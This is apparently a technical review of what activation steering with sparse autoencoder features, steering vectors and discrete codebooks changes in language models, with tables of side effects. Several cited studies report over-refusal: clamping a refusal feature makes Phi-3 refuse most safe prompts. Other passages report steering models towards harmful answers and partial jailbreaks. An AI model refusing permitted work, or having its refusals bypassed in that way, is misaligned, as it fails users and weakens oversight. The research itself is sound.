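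Of twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, including AxBench and SAE-TS, only two checked control specificity and none checked robust specificity. Goyal and Daumé left SAE features out of their own experiments because earlier results with them were mixed, so it is still unknown whether steering with these features weakens a model's defences in the same way.

### Why other features move

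When two feature directions overlap, a push along one raises the reading of the other, as in the worked example with three features. That example looked only at the layer where the intervention takes place. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, extends the idea to later layers with a first-order approximation. Let $\varphi_j(h)$ be the strength of feature $j$ at a later layer when the activation at the steered layer is $h$. Adding $\alpha d_f$ then changes this strength by

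$$\varphi_j(h + \alpha d_f) - \varphi_j(h) \;\approx\; \alpha\, \nabla \varphi_j(h) \cdot d_f.$$

The gradient $\nabla \varphi_j(h)$ measures how sensitive the later feature is to each coordinate of $h$, including the effect of all the layers in between. Two features can therefore affect each other even if their decoder vectors are perpendicular. The gradient also depends on $h$, so the same change to $h$ can affect different features in different contexts.

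The approximation also suggests why side effects spread to more features as the steering strength rises. Suppose the dot product is 0.02 for some later feature, and a researcher counts every feature that moves by more than 0.05. A push of 1 moves this feature by 0.02, too little to count, but a push of 5 moves it by 0.1. Most of these dot products are probably small, but an SAE has tens of thousands of features, so a stronger push can move many of them past 0.05.

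Duan presents the formula as motivation rather than as a finding, but measurements from another study fit it well. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports how much a difference-of-means vector changed the next-token probabilities of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with the change from random directions of matched size. The values are KL divergences:

| Steering strength | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
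|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.303 |
| Random direction | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.181 |

For a small change $\delta$ in the token scores, the KL divergence is about half the variance of $\delta$ under the model's own probabilities. If $\delta$ is proportional to $\alpha$, as the first-order account implies, the divergence should grow with $\alpha^2$. It does so almost exactly, rising sixteenfold when the strength quadruples from 10 to 40.

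The random directions caused 54% to 60% as much change as the steering vector, so much of the disturbance seems to come from the size of the push rather than the concept. At strength 20, accuracy on MMLU fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, which could be chance, and the random control had a similar effect. The model's ability to answer questions from memory held up until strength 25, then fell from 31.6% to 28.2% at strength 40.

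Side effects can also arise because some features usually occur together. If discussions of one political issue tend to come with certain views on another, the later layers may have learned to treat a feature for the first issue as evidence about the second. Turning up that feature would then change what the model writes about both issues. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that behaviours from different categories share a small subspace of the activations, so steering one affects the others.

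A strong push can also cause harm by moving the activation outside the range that the later layers were trained on. The first-order formula then no longer applies, because the gradient at the original activation doesn't describe the new region. Normalisation makes this worse because each block rescales its input to a roughly fixed length, so a large added vector shrinks everything else. If the original activation has length 100 and the push is perpendicular to it with length 300, the sum has length 316. After rescaling, the original content has about 32% of its former size. Anthropic's warning about states that a model would never reach by itself fits this explanation, but Anthropic hadn't tested the explanation.

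### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Anthropic published one of the first systematic tests of what feature steering changes. It chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, and steered the model with each at strengths between −20 and 20.

Accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical questions was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features. This fits the view that much of the damage depends on how strongly the model is steered, since the strengths are scaled in the same way for every feature.

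Side effects also occurred within the safe range. Raising the strength of a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, so the labels didn't predict which of the two features would affect those answers more.

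The study also found that turning up either of two features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. With the multiple-perspectives feature at strength 5, the age bias score fell by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. This feature did not lower accuracy on the same questions, but the neutrality feature may have lowered it slightly. BBQ lets the model answer that a text doesn't settle the question, so a feature that promotes neutrality might lower the bias score by making the model give this answer more often, even when the text does settle the question.

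These results cover 29 features out of millions and come from multiple-choice tests with only ten sampled answers per question. Preliminary experiments suggested that prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of steering with features, so this problem may not be specific to steering.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

Steering with Anthropic's features changed answers on social questions without much loss of knowledge. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much larger loss when they steered with a safety feature. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, and looked at which features were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped the feature that most reliably increased refusals.

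The table compares this with using a system prompt to ask the model to consider safety. The refusal columns use prompts from WildGuard. GSM8K is a set of school-level math problems.

| Intervention | Refusals, harmful prompts | Refusals, safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
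| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The trade-off worsens quickly at the last step. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals by about 5 percentage points on harmful prompts, but by 28 points on safe prompts, and it halved the mathematics score. In attacks spread over several messages, the higher clamp lowered the average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%. The system prompt lowered it to 29.4% with almost no loss on the benchmarks.

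The steered model lost benchmark points because it gave wrong answers; O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals. On MMLU, it was much more likely to choose option C than any other. Scores fell in every category, including mathematics. The SAE's reconstruction error can't explain the loss, because the procedure added that error back.

To see whether refusal was a special case, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy. This could lower the scores even more than steering refusal did, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering refusal raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but also lowered MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%. The damage therefore isn't limited to safety features or to one model. But O'Brien and colleagues tested only a few features from small SAEs, selected them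 for their effect on one behaviour, and didn't screen them for side effects.

### Tests across many safety behaviours

Later studies measured more behaviours but mostly used vectors other than SAE features. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods, including the difference of means, to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models towards answering harmful requests, making fewer false statements or showing less bias, then tested them on 17 datasets from seven areas of safety.

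They summarise the unintended changes in a measure called *entanglement*. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ the score afterwards, and $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target area, then

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P} (y_d' - y_d)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one of ten datasets moves by 30 points and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is about 9.5, but if all ten move by 3 points, it is 3. The measure also counts an unplanned improvement the same as a decline, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

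Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and in moral and political judgements. A developer who checked only knowledge and reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

The direction of a side effect was often hard to predict. Steering to reduce statements that contradict a given text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Steering towards harmful answers made Llama much more biased but had negligible effects on Qwen's explicit bias. Two methods with the same goal could also have different side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions of the given text, while another increased them.

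They tested two ways of limiting the damage. The first is a check that discards any candidate direction that changes the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. This check requires only a test run, but it rules out some of the most effective directions. Without it, entanglement often more than doubled. The second is conditional steering, based on CAST. For harmful requests, it was as effective as unrestricted steering and brought entanglement close to the level with the check.

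Conditional steering worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so the intervention switched on too often. It also can't limit side effects once it is on. Llama became partly jailbroken and more biased under conditional steering against false statements. Gates that adjust the steering strength for each token, as in DSAS, are more selective, but they also depend on distinguishing relevant inputs from others.

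An average score can also hide which behaviour changed. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered pretrained and fine-tuned models to reduce stereotyped outputs. Steering suppressed the stereotypes as intended in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the aggregate scores concealed. They suspect that fine-tuning concentrates the activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. If so, a feature or vector tested on a base model may be less precise in the chat version that people use.

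Fixed benchmarks also detect only the changes that someone thought to test for. They would probably not have caught the Gemma feature that made the model speak as "we". *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) proposes a more open search, which compares the texts a model writes with and without an intervention in matched contexts and tests the differences statistically. Because it looks for many differences at once, it controls the expected share of its findings that are false. The method can reveal unknown side effects, but only after someone has steered the model and only on the prompts they tried.

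### Predicting side effects from the features

Duan asks whether simple statistics can identify a badly behaved feature before anyone steers with it. The study used 300 SAE features from each of GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's decoder vector once ($\alpha = 1$) at the last token of Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it barely or not at all, and some were chosen at random.

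*Stability* measures whether the feature changes the output in the same way each time. Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in the scores for all possible next tokens in passage $i$, and let $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ be the average change over $n$ passages. Then

$$S_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta\ell})\big|.$$

A value of 1 means that all the changes lie along one line. The measure ignores reversals because it uses the absolute value. For example, a feature that changes two scores by $(1, 0)$ in one passage and by $(-0.5, 0)$ in another has an average effect of $(0.25, 0)$ and a stability of 1, even though it raises a word's score in the first passage and lowers it in the second. Duan also reports a signed version, which would be 0 in this example, but uses the absolute version to test the screening.

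*Collateral spread* measures how many other features change. Duan counts how many of a fixed set of often-active features from an SAE at a later layer change in strength by more than 0.05, averaged over the passages. Dividing this count by the average length of $\Delta\ell_i$ gives the collateral per unit of effect. Without the division, a feature could score well just by having almost no effect. The count can include changes that a user wants, though, since a feature for coffee should also affect later features related to drinks.

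A linear regression predicted the effects of steering a feature from four groups of statistics. These describe the feature's vectors and how close they lie to those of other features; how often and how strongly the feature is active; which features are active at the same time; and how much its decoder vector would directly change the token scores. Duan compared the predictions with the measured effects for features that weren't used to fit the regression.

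The predictions were moderately good. Even without the statistics on how strongly a feature is active, the rank correlation between predicted and actual collateral counts was 0.56 for GPT-2, 0.61 for Pythia, 0.38 for Gemma and 0.63 for Llama. This was better than using only how often or how strongly the feature was active. Absolute stability in Gemma was essentially unpredictable, with a correlation of 0.03. The most informative single statistic differed between models:

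| Model | Best single predictor | What it predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | crowding by similar decoder vectors | collateral count | 0.47 |
| Pythia 70M | direct effect on token scores | collateral count | 0.39 |
| Pythia 70M | crowding by similar decoder vectors | stability | −0.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | length of the encoder vector | signed stability | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | direct effect on token scores | collateral count | 0.46 |
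| Llama 3.1 8B | length of the decoder vector | signed stability | 0.37 |

If the overlap account is right, crowding should be the best predictor of collateral, but it was only in GPT-2. The four settings also used different SAE designs, so the differences may come from the SAEs rather than the models. Either way, a rule found in one model needs to be checked before it is applied to another.

Duan then tested the regression as a filter by using it to rank features that weren't used to fit it. On new passages, Duan compared the features with the cleanest predicted effects to those with the messiest, with 25 to 32 features in each group.

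| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral per unit effect, predicted clean | Collateral per unit effect, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral per unit of effect, which corresponds to roughly 2.7 moved features per passage instead of 3.6. Both groups changed the token scores by nearly the same amount, 12.82 and 12.85, so the difference doesn't come from dividing by the effect. Stability didn't improve significantly in Llama or Gemma, and collateral didn't improve significantly in Pythia. Gemma's improvement in collateral was significant but tiny. Only GPT-2 improved on both measures,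 though the evidence for its improvement in collateral was weaker.

The low stability in the two larger models matters more for steering than the gap between the groups. If a feature changed the output in 256 unrelated directions, the average cosine with their mean would be about $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$. Values around 0.2 are higher, but they still mean that most of a feature's effect depends on the passage. Part of this dependence may come from the weak steering. A change of length 12.8, spread evenly over Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens, alters each score by only about 0.04, which will rarely change what the model writes. In GPT-2, the only model where Duan varied the strength, the advantage in collateral faded at $\alpha = 2$.

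The filter takes little work to apply, but someone first has to steer with a few hundred features and measure the results so that the regression can rank the rest. They have to repeat this for every new model or SAE. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs, which had about 32,000 features, with versions four times as large, the statistics still predicted side effects, but the benefit of screening became less stable. Duan's measures also don't test whether a feature produces the concept a user wants, so a clean feature may fail to do so. A user would still need the output score or something similar to find features that work, and could then use the regression to choose among them.

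### Unreliable effects without an SAE

Difference-of-means vectors don't depend on the quality of an SAE, but they have a similar problem with context. Braun cites work by Tan and colleagues, who could not steer some behaviours at all and found that vectors often failed when the prompt changed.

To test whether the training examples cause steering failures, Braun used seven types of prompt to make vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. The failures therefore seem to depend more on how the model represents a behaviour than on how the researcher words the examples. This fits Braun's conclusion about behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly, a limit that would also apply to a single SAE feature.

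Steering can sometimes be reliable. In *Context-Grounding Gains*, the difference-of-means vector at strength 20 helped on 10.2% of inputs, hurt on none, and left most unchanged.

Researchers can also estimate how reliable a difference-of-means vector will be before steering with it. Braun's predictor measures how closely the differences within training pairs align with the final vector, using numbers already available once the vector is computed. Duan's stability measure applies nearly the same calculation to changes in the output, so it requires steering first. Braun's check isn't available for SAE features because they have no training pairs. Duan tested no difference-of-means vectors and Braun tested no SAE features, so their results don't establish which method is more reliable.

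### Steering only the prompt

Another remedy is to intervene on fewer tokens. Bao and colleagues developed PrOSV, which adds a trained vector at only four prompt tokens, partly to limit the loss of capability. They tested it by steering models towards a concept while the models answered questions from small versions of GSM8K (mathematics) and MMLU (knowledge). The table shows the results for vectors with preference training.

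| Model and benchmark | No steering | Prompting | Vector at every token | Vector at four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | 79.0% | 61.0% | 5.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 93.0% | 88.6% | 4.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge | 54.0% | 53.7% | 37.8% | 51.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, knowledge | 74.0% | 62.1% | 41.3% | 56.2% |
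| Qwen2.5 32B, knowledge | 74.0% | 63.8% | 39.2% | 59.2% |

Steering every token almost destroyed the models' ability to solve the problems. Steering four tokens preserved most of it, but still lowered accuracy by 18 to 29 percentage points. Steering probably harms mathematics most because an answer requires many steps, and a vector that acts on every generated token can disrupt each of them. A method can do well on AxBench and still be unsuitable for ordinary work, because AxBench doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

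Some loss seems unavoidable when a model has to bring an unrelated concept into its answers. Prompting also lowered every score, although it did less damage than either kind of vector. The gap between prompting and PrOSV in mathematics didn't change consistently with model size. It was 11 points on the smallest model, about 22 on Gemma 2 9B and 14 on the larger Qwen model.

Which tokens are steered matters, as well as how many. In a smaller test on Qwen, steering every prompt token with a vector gave a concept rating of 1.58 out of 2 but an overall AxBench score of only 0.88. Steering just the first two and last two prompt tokens lowered the concept rating to 1.33 and raised the overall score to 1.16. Weakening a vector that acts on every token isn't an adequate substitute for steering selected tokens. Bao and colleagues reduced such vectors to 80% and 50% of their strength, but still found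 a poorer balance between benchmark accuracy and resistance to instructions to avoid the concept.

Steering only the prompt cuts the extra computation during use by a factor of 37, but it can weaken control in long contexts. On the long mathematics prompts, the four-token vector scored 0.39 for steering on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.70 for the vector applied at every token. On Qwen, the four-token vector scored higher, at 1.08 compared with 0.90.

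These results apply to vectors trained for the purpose. Bao and colleagues found that the best directions for steering a few prompt tokens differ from those for steering the whole sequence, so existing vectors, including differences of means, can't simply be moved to the new positions. They didn't test SAE features. Zhu and Zhu's finding that steering a short span often keeps much of the control is encouraging, but no training step adapts a feature's fixed decoder direction to the tokens where a user applies it.

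## Fixed codes and graded directions compared

A code's vector is always multiplied by 0 or 1, whereas an SAE feature's direction can be multiplied by any value from zero upwards. In an appendix to the codebook paper, Tamkin and colleagues trace this difference to two views of how a network represents a feature. On one view, features are *directions*, and the distance along a vector shows how strong a feature is or how likely it is to be present. On the other, features are *points*, each either present or absent, with a vector of fixed length.

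Most of their arguments are about interpreting a network, but they also have consequences for steering it.

### The case for points

Users don't have to choose a strength for a code, which, according to Tamkin and colleagues, saves them from trying many magnitudes of a steering vector at each layer. Tuning is a burden because a usable strength depends on the size of the model's activations. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the residual stream had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. They tried strengths of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively, so a strength that is large for Llama would have little effect in Qwen.

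A rule can set the strength of a direction, though. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps each selected feature $i$ to

$$z_i' = m\,\bar z_i,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's mean strength on true-positive cases (correctly detected examples of the target) and $m$ is 1 or 2. With $m$ fixed at 1, the feature becomes an on/off switch with a typical strength built in. Codes also leave something to tune, since the user decides how many of a head's active codes to replace and in how many heads. This choice had a large effect in the topic experiments.

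A second argument for fixed codes is that weak activations are ambiguous. If a feature has a strength of 0.52, higher than on 90% of inputs, it is unclear whether the concept is present. A higher value could mean that the concept is more intense or that the network is more certain of it. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. One feature responds to documentation inside Python code when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, but its weaker activations occur on a wide variety of text unrelated to code.

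But a codebook layer can hide this ambiguity without resolving it. A code with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the activation and one with a similarity of 0.2 both enter the output at full length if they are among the top $k$. Someone who sees that a code is on can't tell whether it matched the activation closely or was only the eighth-best of a poor set. The strength of an SAE feature preserves some of this information.

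Tamkin and colleagues also point out that one direction can carry several features. A network could store one feature in positive values and another in negative values, then read them separately with weights of 1 and −1 followed by a ReLU. It could even distinguish three levels of a single number $x$ by computing

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x,\; 2x - 1,\; 5x - 7).$$

The first entry is the largest when $x$ is below 1, the second between 1 and 2, and the third above 2. Increasing the strength of such a direction would take the model through three different states. This construction is hypothetical, but it would explain why the feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled "AI self-disclaimer" had a different effect at each strength. A code has only one "on" state, so it can't cause this problem by itself.

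The last argument for discrete codes concerns *smuggling*, in which a network passes important information through activations too small for a person to notice. A sparsity penalty like the one used in early SAEs makes most activations small but doesn't force all the small ones to zero. Unselected codes contribute exactly zero, so they can't carry hidden information.

TopK SAEs also set every unselected feature to exactly zero, which removes much of this difference. However, their active features still vary in strength, and Quirke and colleagues worry that uninterpretable information is hidden in the exact values. Codes don't vary in strength, so information can't be hidden in them this way. But with $k = 8$, the choice of codes can carry 91 bits per head, and a person who reads the codes one at a time could miss information in the combination. Information can also bypass the codes. In the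 410-million-parameter model used for topic steering, only the attention heads have codebooks, and the MLP blocks still write continuous vectors into the residual stream.

### The case against points

An obvious objection to fixed codes is that many features come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern and suggest that a network could express degree by using several codes at the same position or at neighbouring ones, or by assigning different codes to different levels. They add that their codebook models still predict text well, but this reply is weak for the larger model, which lost substantial accuracy. Nobody has measured how much of that loss comes from graded features.

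An experiment with a different kind of discrete unit gives a rough idea of what a single bit loses. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trained an autoencoder whose features can only be 0 or 1. In one version, they grouped the bits and turned each group of $C$ bits $b_0, \dots, b_{C-1}$ into a graded strength:

$$z = \frac{\sum_{j=0}^{C-1} 2^j\, b_j}{2^C - 1}.$$

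For example, the three bits 1, 0 and 1 give $(1 + 4)/7 \approx 0.71$. At layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, going from one bit per feature to four lowered the reconstruction loss from 0.0110 to 0.0066 and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. This fits the authors' view that a binary autoencoder splits a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, into several on/off features. A binary representation can therefore still encode a graded attribute, but a user may need to find and set several units to control it.

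Another objection is that a concept might need a combination of codes. Codes 1 and 2 together could stand for happiness, and codes 1 and 3 for cars, in which case code 1 would mean nothing by itself. Tamkin and colleagues reply that the selection rule makes elaborate combinations difficult. A code is selected only if its direction resembles the activation, so an activation that selects codes 1 and 2 has to resemble both directions. They also note that SAE directions could combine in the same way.

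Their reply makes arbitrary combinations unlikely, but a concept can still have several codes. They found 18 codes for video games in four heads. For future work, they suggest looking for codes that regularly fire together, which might reveal groups that represent one feature. SAEs have a similar problem with feature splitting, so neither codes nor SAE features have a clear advantage here.

Conversely, one code can stand for several features, as in the state-machine model, where some codes responded to more than one state. Tamkin and colleagues think that a larger codebook, or a $k$ that varies with the input, might help, but they don't know whether either would solve the problem. For steering, the harm depends on what the merged features have in common. If two states lead to nearly the same next tokens, a code for both will have the intended effect whichever state the user had in mind. If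 a code merges two unrelated topics, turning it on may produce the wrong one. The Python feature shows that an SAE feature can be mixed too, although a user may be able to avoid the mixture by steering at strengths where the feature has a clear meaning.

### What each operation adds

Replacing an active code $c_{\mathrm{old}}$ with a new code $c_{\mathrm{new}}$ changes the layer's output by the difference between them, while clamping an SAE feature changes the activation by a multiple of its direction:

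$$\Delta_{\mathrm{code}} = c_{\mathrm{new}} - c_{\mathrm{old}}, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{clamp}} = (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f.$$

In the first formula, the pair of codes determines the step size. Two perpendicular codes of length 1, for example, always give a step of length $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. But the old code varies between tokens, so the step does too. In the second formula, the user sets the step size by choosing $\alpha$.

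A code swap is equivalent to two clamps if we treat each code as a direction whose strength is 1 when the code is on and 0 when it is off. Clamping the old code to 0 adds $-c_{\mathrm{old}}$, and clamping the new one to 1 adds $c_{\mathrm{new}}$. Arithmetically, codes are therefore directions with two permitted strengths, with exactly $k$ of them on. A trained-in codebook differs in that the rest of the network learned to work with those two strengths, while a frozen model has had no training on the values that a user gives to an SAE feature.

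The *dose* of a code intervention can still vary in steps. If a user replaces a set $R$ of $m$ active codes with copies of a target code $c^*$, the output changes by

$$\sum_{i \in R} (c^* - c_i).$$

With $k = 8$, $m$ can take nine values from 0 to 8. At $m = 8$, the head outputs $8c^*$, which never happens in normal use because the layer always picks eight different codes. If those eight codes were perpendicular and of length 1, their sum would have length $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$, whereas $8c^*$ has length 8. Active codes probably point in fairly similar directions, so the real increase should be smaller. Even so, the intervention with the best topic results was a strong push that the network hadn't trained on, much like clamping an SAE feature far above its maximum.

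*Suppressing* a concept is simpler with directions. The user can lower $\alpha$ to zero or below, whereas a codebook has no negative codes. If the user deletes a code, the layer adds up fewer than $k$ codes, which is also outside its training. The user could instead substitute the next most similar code, but that code may carry much of the same content. Suppose $k = 1$, the activation is $(3, 4)$, and the user bans the best match, $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the next best is $(0, 1)$, its dot product with the banned code is 0.8, so the layer still writes 80% as much along the banned direction as before. TRACE addresses a related problem by pairing each harmful code with a benign one, but its edits are graded. Tamkin and colleagues' text experiments only switch topics on, so they don't test suppression.

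The two methods have different limits on combining concepts. Each head can hold only $k$ codes at once, so a model with $k = 1$ can't combine two in the same head. This limit also bounds the total push. Directions have no such bound, and adding $n$ perpendicular directions of length 1, each at strength $\alpha$, gives a push of length $\alpha\sqrt n$. The sum of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's three Gemma directions had length 1.724, almost exactly $\sqrt 3$. Their three Qwen directions overlapped more and their sum had length 1.91, so steering against all three at −500 was about as large a push as steering against one at −955. Combining directions at their usual strengths therefore increases the total push, and a user has to scale each one down to keep the total constant.

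### Sentiment and month names

Sentiment comes in degrees, so continuous directions should suit it better than discrete codes. The one-layer TinyStories model has a code for negative emotions that is active around "scared", "nervous" and "fearful". Turning it on might make a story more negative, but a user can't adjust its strength to choose a level between uneasy and terrified. A user could look for a separate code for each level, or activate the same code in more or fewer places, but Tamkin and colleagues tried neither.

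A direction provides the intermediate settings that a fixed code lacks, but the text may still change abruptly, as when "bland" jumped to "tasty" in the GPT-2 experiments that Subramani describes. Words are discrete, so a small step along the direction may only change how likely each word is. The share of positive answers over many samples might then change gradually, even if each answer looks either changed or unchanged.

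Month names should suit codes better, since which month a text names is not a matter of degree. But the month code that Tamkin and colleagues found in the 410-million-parameter model is active on August, September and December when they follow a preposition. Turning it on would presumably make the model more likely to name a month without determining which. To change August to September, a user would need a separate code for each, and the swap would add $c_{\mathrm{Sep}} - c_{\mathrm{Aug}}$. With an SAE that had a feature for each month, the user could do the same by clamping the August feature to zero and the September feature to August's original strength.

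A network can represent a category without a discrete unit, and the discrete units it does learn may not divide the categories as a person would. The theoretical case for using directions for sentiment is stronger, because a single code has no intermediate settings. But no experiment has compared the two methods on either concept.

### Binary features beside a frozen model

A binary SAE separates the effect of on/off units from the effect of retraining the network. Quirke and colleagues took a TopK SAE and replaced every positive strength with 1:

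$$\hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i b_i\, d_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

They focused on *transcoders*, which have the same structure as SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Like SAEs, these binary coders are separate from the language model and use different vectors to detect and write a feature, whereas a codebook uses the same vector for both.

On SmolLM2 135M, binary features were at least as interpretable as continuous ones at every layer and sparsity level, measured by how well a language model could recognise a feature's activations from its description. However, putting the binary coders' output into the language model raised the prediction loss more than putting in the continuous coders' output. The binary coders also produced more features that were active very often. In one layer, the most frequent was active on over half of all tokens, while no continuous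 feature was active on more than 10%. These frequent features tended to be hard to interpret.

Their effect on the average depends on how the researchers weight it. Suppose 99 features each have an interpretability score of 0.9 and are active on 0.1% of tokens, and one feature has a score of 0.4 and is active on half of them. The ordinary average is about 0.90, but the average weighted by how often each feature is active is about 0.48. In the experiment, weighting by frequency erased the binary coders' advantage and put the continuous coders slightly ahead.

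Quirke and colleagues suggest that information weak activations would have carried moves into these frequent features. If they are right, making activations binary moves mixed meanings into the frequent features instead of removing them. They don't recommend binary coders for most purposes, and propose mixing binary and continuous features. For steering, though, the frequency-weighted score may understate the value of binary coders. It reflects what a person sees when reading all the features active on a typical token, but a user who needs only one feature for steering can ignore the frequent ones.

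The result may also depend on scale. On the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the binary transcoder scored higher by both averages:

| Interpretability test | Average | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this highlighted token one that activates the feature? | unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Is this highlighted token one that activates the feature? | weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Does this passage activate the feature? | unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
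| Does this passage activate the feature? | weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

These figures come from a single training run, while the smaller model had three runs for each setting. High scores can also be misleading. A binary feature for the verb "search" had a perfect score, but it stayed off on several uses of the word. The test missed this because its negative examples were random passages, which rarely contained "search".

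Quirke and colleagues measured the effect of removing features, but didn't test steering. They sorted the features of one binary transcoder by interpretability into groups with about the same total number of activations, then set each group to zero. Zeroing almost any group raised the language model's loss by a similar amount, with a larger increase for only two groups, both made up of very interpretable features. The experiment doesn't show what adding a feature would do to a text.

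Cho and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B with their binary autoencoder and with several SAEs. They gave the model movie reviews to classify, with either eight solved examples in the prompt or none. For each feature, they took the difference between its average activation in the two conditions, and they kept the 256 largest differences. Each autoencoder's decoder turned these into a vector, which they added at layer 11 to the last token of prompts without examples. The binary autoencoder's vector improved accuracy more than the SAEs' vectors did.

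This test is the closest to a direct comparison of discrete and continuous units, but its intervention was graded. A feature that was on in 80% of one set and 30% of the other received a weight of 0.5, and a multiplier then scaled the whole vector. The test covers one task at one layer and measures classification, so it doesn't show how well either kind of unit controls free text. Some of the baselines may also have been poor. At layer 5, for example, one type of SAE had only 17 active features out of 8,192.

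Cho and colleagues also report that their autoencoder avoids features that are active almost everywhere, unlike Quirke and colleagues' binary coders. Part of this difference may come from a training loss that discourages such features, but the measure of activity matters too. For a bit $b$ with average value $\bar b$, it is

$$\beta = \log_2 |b - \bar b|.$$

If a feature is on for 90% of inputs, $\beta$ is about −3.3 when it is on and −0.15 when it is off. The measure therefore counts the feature as more active when it is off, which is its rarer state, so a feature that is nearly always on looks sparse.

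### Where the costs fall

A codebook trained into a model lowers its accuracy and speed on every request, including requests that nobody steers. An SAE beside a frozen model costs nothing until someone intervenes, but the harm can then be severe. Which is better depends partly on how often steering is needed. Let $c$ be the codebook's permanent loss, $s_{\mathrm{code}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ the extra losses while steering, and $p$ the share of requests that are steered. The codebook does less harm overall only if

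$$c + p\,s_{\mathrm{code}} < p\,s_{\mathrm{SAE}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_{\mathrm{SAE}} - s_{\mathrm{code}} > \frac{c}{p}.$$

The 410-million-parameter model lost 3.8 points of next-token accuracy. To make up for this, codes would have to save 38 points on each steered request if a developer steered one request in ten, or 3.8 points if the developer steered every request. Keeping the original model for unsteered requests would avoid the loss on those requests but would require storing two models. $s_{\mathrm{code}}$ is unknown because Tamkin and colleagues didn't measure how steering affects the model's other abilities.

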